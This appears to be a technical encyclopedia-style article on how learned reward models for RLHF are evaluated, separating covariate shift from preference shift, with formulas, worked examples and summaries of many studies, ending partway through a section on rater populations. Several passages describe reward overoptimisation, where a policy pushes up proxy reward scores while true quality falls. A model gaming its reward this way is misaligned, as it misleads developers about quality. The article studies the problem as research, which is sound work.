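# Covariate shift and preference shift in the evaluation of learned reward models

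## How reward models are tested, and what can change between training and use

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a single number, higher for better responses. To build one, developers of AI assistants show raters two responses to the same prompt, record which one each rater picks, and adjust the model until its scores reproduce the picks as closely as possible. They then use the scores in place of raters' judgments. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates responses to many prompts and is trained to produce responses that score well. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts and to filter training data.

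In use, a reward model receives prompts and responses that were not in its training data, and most of the people who rely on it did not label that data. Its rankings may therefore match people's choices less often than they did in testing. This can happen through covariate shift, where the inputs change but people would still label any given input the same way, or through preference shift, where people label the same inputs differently. Either shift can lower a test score, and evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which one caused the drop.

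### From choices to scores

Raters' choices depend on many details of how they are collected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure behind a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. The researchers took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations, generated responses with 17 language models, and showed each pair of responses to three to five people. Each rater scored the pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified the score in a sentence or two. The scale had no neutral step, but raters could declare neither response valid. The guidelines also influenced the choices. For instance, people rating computer code had to consider whether it had enough comments. Raters could search the web but could not consult a language model.

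Wang and colleagues then cleaned the results. They dropped any pair for which at least one rater had declared neither response valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings that were closest together, dropped the pair if those three still differed widely, and otherwise used their rounded average as the label. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), which they attribute partly to the cleaning. Comparisons on which people sincerely differ were among the most likely to be removed, so the figure doesn't measure agreement across all the original pairs.

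Training usually discards the strength of a preference as well. Most developers, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reduce a graded scale to a bare record of one chosen and one rejected response. To get from such records to scores, one needs an assumption about how choices arise from quality, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that a rater picks $y_1$ is then

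$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which comes to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

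where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair that the model ranks the right way round by two points adds about 0.13 to the total, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round by two points adds about 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change any prediction. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't show which response is better, so tests of reward models compare only responses to the same prompt.

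The formula also cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from uncertainty within each rater. If 60% of raters pick response A over response B, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The result is the same whether each rater has a 60% chance of picking A, or 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. The result depends on whom the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they minimised. A reward model's scores therefore always reflect a particular rater pool, the group of people or models whose choices supplied the labels.

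### Accuracy and calibration

To test a reward model, researchers hold back some labelled pairs from training and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it fails. Guessing at random between two responses gives an accuracy of 50%. Some newer benchmarks offer one good response among four, where guessing gives 25%, so scores from the two formats cannot be compared directly.

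Accuracy takes no notice of how far apart the scores are: a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. Calibration does take notice. A model is well calibrated if, among the pairs on which the Bradley–Terry formula gives 80%, about 80% of the labels go the predicted way. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, sort the test pairs into ten bins by the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to whichever response it ranks first. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of pairs:

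$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\big|.$$

LeVine and colleagues report that a public reward model had an accuracy of 72.3% and an expected calibration error of 14.5%, even on summaries like those it was trained on. This means that its predicted probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 14.5 percentage points on average.

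Calibration is hard to measure on individual pairs. Checking whether a 70% prediction on one pair is right would ideally take dozens of people judging that pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a study of language models as judges, finds that most existing datasets have too few raters per item for reliable probabilities. To get enough ratings, the study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of human raters.

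### What can change

Let $X$ stand for everything the reward model sees in a comparison, that is the prompt and both responses, and let $Y$ be the label, the record of which response is better. The probability of meeting a given input with a given label splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

$P(X)$ describes which comparisons come up and how often. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the labelling rule, the probability that the label favours one response over the other, given the prompt and both responses. This split matches the order of events, since a rater reads the comparison before choosing a response.

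Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while the labelling rule, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. It occurs when a reward model trained on questions about cooking is used to score answers about tax law, and the original raters' judgement of tax answers is still the one that counts. Preference shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. It occurs when professional cooks replace home cooks as raters and choose differently between the same answers about cooking. The two shifts often happen together, for example when an assistant launches in a new country and gets new questions from new people.

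The term "covariate shift" predates reward models. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied sample surveys and designed experiments in which the covariates, or input variables, are distributed differently in the sample than in the population. Shimodaira corrected for this by giving more weight to observations whose inputs are more common in the population than in the sample (importance weighting). Later writers used the term inconsistently, so Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed standard definitions. Under one definition they collected, from Cieslak and Chawla, covariate shift occurs when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for a change in $P(X)$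 alone and use "concept shift" for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ alone. Preference shift is concept shift in preference data.

Whether the inputs or the relation between inputs and labels tends to change depends on the field. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that input changes predominate in computer vision because people label images consistently, while in tables of data about people the relation between inputs and labels often changes because the tables lack variables that matter. Preference data are like images in that people label rich inputs, but like tables in that a reward model usually lacks some of what shaped the label, such as who the rater was (hidden context). Two people who agree that a photograph shows a dog may well disagree about which of two cover letters is better. Much of the dispute over reward models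 depends on how often people disagree about such preferences, which is an empirical question.

Label shift is distinct from both covariate shift and preference shift. It is a change in how common each label is, $P(Y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift. It suits problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In an epidemic, more people have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same. Label shift matters little in pairwise data, because the label records only whether the better response came first or second, and shuffling the order can make the two equally common. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes calibration on test sets that contain every pair in both orders with the label flipped, which fixes $P(Y)$ at one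 half. Label shift would matter more if raters graded single responses as acceptable or unacceptable.

Labels also contain random noise, because people are not perfectly consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier answers hidden. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the changed answers may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. If we ignore ties and treat each answer as an independent draw from a fixed probability, 68% agreement implies that no predictor could match more than 80% of such choices.

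$P(Y \mid X)$ already includes this kind of noise, since it is a probability that can lie between 0 and 1. If raters are equally noisy in training and in use, the labelling rule has not changed, and the noise only limits the accuracy that any model can reach. A more careless pool of raters has a different rule, with every probability pulled towards one half. By the definition, this is a preference shift even if nobody's tastes differ. Two sessions three days apart also cannot show whether a participant answered at random or changed their mind.

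### Other meanings of "preference shift"

The phrase "preference shift" has at least two other uses. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) use it for the gap between two preference datasets of the same broad category. They train reward models on one and test them on the other, for instance on HelpSteer3 and then on helpfulness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They say that the prompts, the style of the responses, the instructions to raters and the raters' criteria may all differ between two such datasets, so a fall in accuracy combines the effects of changes in $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ in unknown proportions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues largely set aside cases where both change, because they considered them rarer than cases where only one does and too hard to solve, but in work on preferences both change whenever one dataset replaces another.

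In research on recommender systems, "preference shift" refers to a change in people's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models users whose preferences change in response to what the system shows them, and studies how to detect and discourage a system that makes its users easier to satisfy. Its baseline is the drift that would occur if the recommendations were random. Such a change in taste can cause a preference shift in the sense of a changed labelling rule, because the same person would now label the same pair differently. But the paper is about the system's influence on its users and whether that influence is acceptable, and a labelling rule can also change without that influence, when different people do the labelling.

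### What the labels are for

The raters who label the training data may apply a different labelling rule from the people among whom the model is used. Neither rule necessarily matches the target standard, which is whatever the developers want the labels to track, such as correctness or the approval that a well-informed person would give. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. People make these judgements under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, and a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the chosen response is often incorrect, though better than the one it was compared with.

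The target standard has to be kept separate because it can differ from the labels even without any shift. If the training raters and the eventual users both tend to favor confident errors, and the inputs stay the same, then $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ are constant and pairwise accuracy does not fall, but the reward model keeps scoring confident errors highly. Conversely, if better-informed raters replace the old pool, a model trained on the old labels loses accuracy against the new ones, and the drop exposes a fault that had been there from the start.

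In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests that score a reward model against known correct answers from tests that score it against the choices of people or of a language model acting as judge. They chose to test correctness, citing the subjectivity of preferences. For factual questions, they asked two language models whether each response was accurate and assigned a label only if both agreed. For mathematics, they took a majority vote over answers and then checked every item by hand. These labels are good evidence of correctness, but like preference labels, they come from a pool of raters that make errors.

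### One symptom, two causes

The two shifts are easy to mistake for each other. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the inputs are easy and 20% are hard, and that the model's ranking matches the raters' choice on 90% of the easy inputs and 60% of the hard ones. Its accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

A pure covariate shift could reverse the mix, so that 20% of the inputs are easy and 80% hard, while the raters stay the same. Accuracy would then fall to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of input as before.

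If the inputs stay the same as in the original mix, but a new rater pool reverses the old pool's label on a random 10% of comparisons, the model's accuracy falls from 84% to 77.2%. Nine tenths of the original matches remain, which is 75.6% of all comparisons. One tenth of the 16% that were misses become matches, which adds 1.6 percentage points.

The drops differ in size only because of the numbers chosen. A milder change of mix, to about 57% easy inputs, also produces 77.2%:

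| Situation | Easy inputs | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Mix reversed, same raters | 20% | 90% | 60% | 66% |
| Same mix, new pool reverses 10% of labels | 80% | 82% | 58% | 77.2% |
| Milder change of mix, same raters | 57.3% | 90% | 60% | 77.2% |

The columns for easy and hard inputs distinguish the bottom two rows, but the last column alone does not. Filling in those two columns requires knowing which inputs are hard and having labels from the new pool. Calibration can also help tell the rows apart. If the model's probabilities had been exactly 90% on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones, the change of mix would leave its calibration error at zero, whereas the new pool would raise it to 6.8 points. Calibration helps much less with a model whose calibration error is already fourteen points before any shift, like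 the one LeVine and colleagues tested.

The result in this example also depends on the reversals being random. Accuracy would drop to 74% if the new pool's reversals all fell on pairs where the model agreed with the old raters, and rise to 94% if they all fell on pairs where it disagreed with them. A preference shift can therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged or even improve it, so a steady test score does not prove that the labelling rule has stayed the same.

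The remedy depends on whether the mix of inputs or the pool of raters has changed. When the mix has changed, the developers can collect more labels on hard inputs from the old raters, or give more weight to the hard inputs already in the training data. This helps to the extent that the errors come from the model rather than from disagreement among raters. If the raters split 60 to 40 on every hard pair, more labels cannot raise accuracy on those pairs above 60%. When the pool has changed, more labels from the old raters are of limited use, because even a model that reproduced the old labels perfectly would match only 90% of the new ones. The developers need labels from the new pool, but first they need to decide whether the new pool's choices should be the target standard, and they cannot decide that from accuracy figures.

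Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the same point about prediction in general, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the old data can help. It may have kinds of people who hardly appear in the West Virginia data, which calls for a survey of those groups. Or people with the same recorded characteristics may have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new labels from Maryland or an additional variable that accounts for the difference. Their method assigns a share of the drop in accuracy to each cause. It can compare the two labelling rules only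 on inputs that are reasonably common in both states, known as their shared support.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, it is unclear whether a difference in ratings comes from the raters or the prompts. Ratings for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster around a clear preference for one response or the other, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Scale AI supplied the raters for the first group and Translated supplied those for the second, and the two firms may have trained their raters differently in how strongly to state a preference. The second is that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. The coding prompts came from the same older collection and still received strong ratings from Scale AI's raters,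 but this is only weak evidence for the first explanation because coding and multilingual prompts are so different. The data could have settled the question if each firm's raters had also judged a sample of the other's pairs.

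## The view that inputs change and the labelling rule stays fixed

Much research on reward models removes the ambiguity in data like HelpSteer3 by assuming that the labelling rule stays the same and only the inputs change. Under this assumption, a reward model fails because its training data did not cover the prompts or responses it later has to score. Researchers adopt the assumption because it is roughly right in many settings and gives them a problem they can measure, though few defend it as a general truth about people's preferences.

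The best argument for the assumption is that responses can change much faster than raters do. Developers give raters written guidelines, which can stay the same across many training runs, while reinforcement learning can transform the responses within a single run. The language model being trained, called the policy, starts out writing responses like those the raters compared, and each update moves it towards responses that the reward model scores higher. This can lead to overoptimisation even if no rater's preferences change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe overoptimisation as a rise in the reward model's scores while the quality of the responses, as people judge it, stagnates or falls.

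For some tasks, the labelling rule is fixed almost by construction. A unit test gives the same result on a program no matter who wants it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) relies on this to extend its guarantees to new prompts, assuming that developers can run the same mathematics checker on new problems or the same kind of test on new code. Written guidelines also help fix the rule for summaries and advice, though much less exactly.

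If the labelling rule stays fixed, developers can also correct the reward model's errors by asking the original raters to label the new responses. They need no labels to measure how far the inputs have moved, because they can compute the probability that the old and new policies each assign to a given response.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed for surveys and experiments, follows directly from the assumption. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of comparisons in training, $q(x)$ the distribution in use, and $\ell(x,y)$ the reward model's loss on comparison $x$ with label $y$. The developers want a low average loss in use but have labels only from training. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ connects the two:

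$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \sum_x q(x)\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)],$$

with $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. A comparison that is four times as common in use as in training counts four times. The derivation needs $p(x)$ to be above zero wherever $q(x)$ is. It also uses the same $P(y \mid x)$ for training and use. If the two rules differed, the weight would need a second factor, the ratio of the new label probability to the old one, and nobody can compute that without labels from the new raters.

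In the earlier example, the mix changes from 80% easy inputs to 20%, so easy inputs get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and hard ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted accuracy on the old test set is 0.8 × 0.25 × 90% + 0.2 × 4 × 60% = 66%, which is the accuracy on the new mix.

Weighting has a cost, because the estimate now depends heavily on a few examples. By a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 1,000 comparisons weighted this way carry about as much information as 308 unweighted ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the same quantity to limit how wrong an unweighted reward model can become. The gap between the average learned reward and the average true reward under the new policy is at most

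$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)^2]}\;\times\;\text{(root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution)}.$$

The first factor is 1 when nothing has shifted and about 1.8 in the example.

For language models the weights can be astronomically large. Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight for a pair of responses as

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

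where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The prompt probabilities cancel because the prompts are the same, and the label probabilities cancel because the rule is the same. If the new policy makes every word of two 100-word responses just 10% more probable, the weight is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million.

### When covariate shift does lasting harm

More data can undo some of the harm from covariate shift, but not all of it. A reward model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly. That setting gives the lowest expected loss on every comparison, and therefore on any mix of comparisons. Given enough varied data, ordinary training will find it, and weighting the data to match a new mix would only add variance. Accuracy may still fall if raters are more evenly split on the comparisons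 in the new mix, but no other reward model would do better.

Suppose instead that raters prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. If it trains mostly on short answers, it learns that longer is better. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards 600-word answers, a range in which raters prefer shorter ones. Giving enough weight to the few long answers in the training data would make the line slope downwards, which would be right for the new policy's answers but wrong for short ones. A model flexible enough to learn that the preference reverses at 300 words would not need this reweighting. If no training answer exceeds 300 words, neither reweighting nor a more flexible model will help, because the labels contain no information about longer answers.

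Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that people's true reward function generally lies outside what these models can represent. In that case, the loss on the new policy's responses generally stays above the achievable minimum, however many labels the developers collect on the old policy's responses. Missing support is a separate problem. Language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so the support condition always holds in theory. But a response with a one-in-a-billion probability under the old policy is unlikely to appear among 100,000 training pairs, and a response that isn't in the data can't be weighted.

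Ackermann and colleagues tested the correction on a summarisation task, with a strong reward model standing in for human raters. After standard reinforcement learning, a policy with one billion parameters beat reference summaries 62.9% of the time. When they retrained the reward model with importance weights between stages, the figure rose to 73.6%. The weights may have contributed little to this gain, which would weaken its support for the coverage view. To control the variance, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of 190 million to about 1.02. They also changed the penalty on the policy's drift, measuring distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with a single run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain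 came without any reweighting.

### Experiments that kept the labels fixed

LeVine and colleagues ran one of the early controlled tests in 2023. They took pairs of summaries that people had compared in English, machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original labels. The averages over the three languages were:

| Source texts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
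|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the texts they summarised. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with an adjustable probability. Even when the source text was completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. The model was probably choosing between summaries largely by how they read, with little regard to the source text, so the smaller drop from translating source texts is weak evidence that reward models cope well with new prompts.

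In the same experiment, light damage to the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on intact text. Slightly unfamiliar responses therefore harm calibration more than bizarre ones, and reinforcement learning produces the slightly unfamiliar ones first. Accuracy fell similarly on GENIES, a set of tests from the same year, when prompts and responses changed together. *Reward Auditor* (2025) has since applied separate prompt and response perturbations to newer reward models.

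Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used natural data and held the source of the labels fixed. They compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is based on how much training has raised the response's probability. To change only the prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on the same labellers' comparisons of news summaries. To change only the responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 and had GPT-4 label them by the original protocol. Ordinary reward models did better than the implicit reward under both shifts.

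Lin and colleagues also tested models on other datasets, where both the raters and the inputs differ. An ordinary reward model with two billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, fell from 77.5% accuracy on its own test set to an average of 65.6% on five others. It is not known how much of that drop is due to the raters. One result favours the coverage view. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two responses, the UltraFeedback model, trained on GPT-4's labels, matched 74.4% of the votes, and a model trained on Arena votes matched 74.1%. Replacing human voters with GPT-4 seems not to have reduced accuracy, though UltraFeedback is about fifteen times as large as the Arena dataset, and the extra data may have hidden a difference in the labelling rule. On Anthropic's human comparisons, the UltraFeedback model reached only 58.0%, against 70.4% for a model trained on them.

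In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters, which supplied every label. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then selected or trained for responses that the proxy scored highly and tracked the gold model's scores for the same responses. The gold score rose and then fell. Since the gold model never changed, preference shift cannot have contributed to the fall.

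The results fit simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the responses have moved. The gold score is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it declines. In best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed doubles the distance at which the peak occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and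 similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to responses that leave the proxy's training distribution. They show that simple random noise in the proxy would slow the rise of the gold score but could not make it fall. They also find that $\beta$ shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. If the gold model labels fresh responses at $k$ points during optimization, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, their formula predicts that these new labels from the same source should raise the final score by $\beta d \ln k$, although this is not a measured result.

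The experiment shows that covariate shift is enough to cause overoptimisation, but not how much of the overoptimisation in real RLHF it causes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people intend is another source, and that their setting excludes it.

### Remedies that need few or no new labels

The obvious remedy is to have the same raters judge the latest responses, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *MetaRM* that a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt move closer together as the policy changes. Each step of their training method first samples unlabelled responses from the current policy and adjusts the reward model to spread their scores apart. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old labelled pairs using the adjusted parameters, and applies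 the gradient to the original parameters. In effect, the model learns most from the old pairs that also help it separate the new responses.

With this method Dou and colleagues improved a policy over several rounds without new preference labels. In human evaluations on 100 helpfulness prompts, the policy's responses beat the starting model's 44% of the time after one round, 69% after three and 65% after four. For summaries the figure peaked at 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth. The decline is to be expected, because unlabelled responses don't show which of them people would choose, so spreading the scores helps only as long as the reward model has learned the right distinctions from the old pairs. Dou and colleagues also needed human or GPT-4 judgements to know when to stop. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) likewise keeps adapting the reward model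 to the current policy's responses, and reports faster training and better results on the true reward.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim to protect against future changes in the prompts by training on the worst reweighting of each batch of comparisons within a distance $\rho$ of equal weights. For the distance they mainly use (total variation), the worst reweighting moves a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. At $\rho = 0.2$, the average score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 72.3% to 72.9%, which is within the margin of error. Reasoning improved from 66.8% to 71.4%, while the harder chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. At $\rho = 1$, the average fell to 46.4%.

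Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the very large class of shifts that the model then has to withstand. Label noise probably contributes, since the highest-loss pair in a batch may be one that a rater got wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) apply worst-case weighting to segments of the policy's responses and gain 4.4 points on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Their method makes the policy more robust, but this result doesn't show whether the reward model ranks unfamiliar responses any better.

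Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs and trust the reward scores less there. LeVine and colleagues used the energy score, $-\log(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward scores of the two responses. Given one translated and one untranslated comparison, it ranked them correctly about 73% of the time when the summaries were translated and 63% when only the source texts were, compared with 50% by chance. The energy score may be weak partly because it depends on the overall level of the reward scores, which Bradley–Terry training does not determine.

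*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It treats a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unfamiliar, and lowers that response's score accordingly before picking the best of up to 512. The method requires only prompts, not labels. Other methods estimate the reward model's uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by ambiguity in the human data from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned, and only the second kind is a coverage problem. *RewardUQ* finds that no method of estimating uncertainty is best in every case.

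Developers who can collect only a limited number of new labels have to decide what to label. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most, and have a single judge decide those. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which studies how well a learned model separates successful from failed runs by AI agents, suggests that new tasks need labels more than new policies do. On runs by an agent absent from training, the model's AUROC, a measure of separation for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.795 after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two, close to the roughly 0.86 for familiar agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the model did no better than an untrained encoder, regardless of the amount of training data.

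This seems to contradict LeVine and colleagues, who found that new responses were harder for reward models than new prompts. But translating a text doesn't change the kind of summary it needs, while a new benchmark involves a different kind of task.

### Whether the labels really stayed fixed

All these experiments depend on the labels staying correct after the inputs change, and LeVine and colleagues concede that this is doubtful in part of their work. When they replaced or removed most of the words, they could not tell whether the original preference would still hold. Someone comparing two strings of nearly random words would mostly have to guess. The labelling rule for those inputs is then close to 50–50, whatever the original label was, so low accuracy against the original labels is weak evidence about the reward model.

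Translation is a much milder change, but it could still reverse some preferences, because a summary that won for being better written may lose its advantage in a clumsy translation. Suppose the reward model predicted bilingual raters' choices as accurately on the translated summaries as on the English ones, and translation reversed a random share $f$ of the labels. Measured accuracy would be 72.3% − 44.6% × $f$, and the observed 65.7% would require $f$ to be about 15%. That seems high for competent translation of short summaries, so most of the drop is probably a real failure of the reward model. Bilingual raters could check this by judging a sample in both languages.

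Newer tests make the same assumption less obviously. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a current reward model to score the same responses under two versions of a prompt that differ only in a demographic attribute. Responses generated for the version with a white person scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the one with a black person. Responses generated for the version with a black person also scored higher under the white version, but by only 0.153. The difference between these shifts, about 0.18, is meaningful, whereas an equal shift for all responses would mean little because the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a free constant for each prompt. The difference shows that the reward model favours responses tailored to the attribute in the prompt.

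Whether that is an error depends on what people would choose. For most questions, raters would presumably want the same answer in both versions, so a reward model that ranks the answers differently has picked up a bias. For a question about skin care, they might reasonably want different answers, and a reward model that gave both versions the same ranking would be wrong. A test that uses the same label for both versions assumes that raters' preferences don't change between them.

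## The view that preferences themselves differ and change

Other researchers doubt that the labelling rule stays fixed. Raters and users may disagree from the start, and either group may change its mind later. If so, a reward model could be trained on every kind of prompt and response and still rank responses in an order its users reject.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences are the main concern. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses with their own model, so they can inspect both, collect more of whatever is missing and refresh both as the policy changes. They have no such control over preferences. Human raters are subjective and inconsistent, and may judge differently on another day. Language models that stand in for them make their own errors. Kim and colleagues expect this uncertainty to persist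 however much data developers collect.

The argument works better for training than for use. Developers choose the training prompts but not the prompts users type, and reinforcement learning still changes the responses. More labels also resolve some of the uncertainty about preferences, since a hundred votes on one pair would show quite precisely how one pool of raters splits. But those votes wouldn't show how a different pool would split, so proponents of the coverage view cannot answer this part of the argument by collecting more data from the same raters.

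### Four sources of change

The labelling rule can change because different people do the judging, time has passed, the raters have new instructions, or the same raters are in a different state, such as tired or distressed. The remedy depends on the cause. If the population is new, developers need labels from that population, and if time has passed, they need recent labels. Developers write the instructions themselves, so they know when these changed and can have old comparisons judged again. If raters are tired, they need better working conditions, because more labels collected under the old conditions would have the same problem.

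### Different populations

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions seven public reward models favour. Yang gave each model a survey question as the prompt and each possible answer as a response, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentages of people in various demographic groups who chose each answer. One of the datasets, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from surveys of Americans, with answers reported for 60 groups. Another, PRISM, contains feedback from people in many countries on their own conversations with language models.

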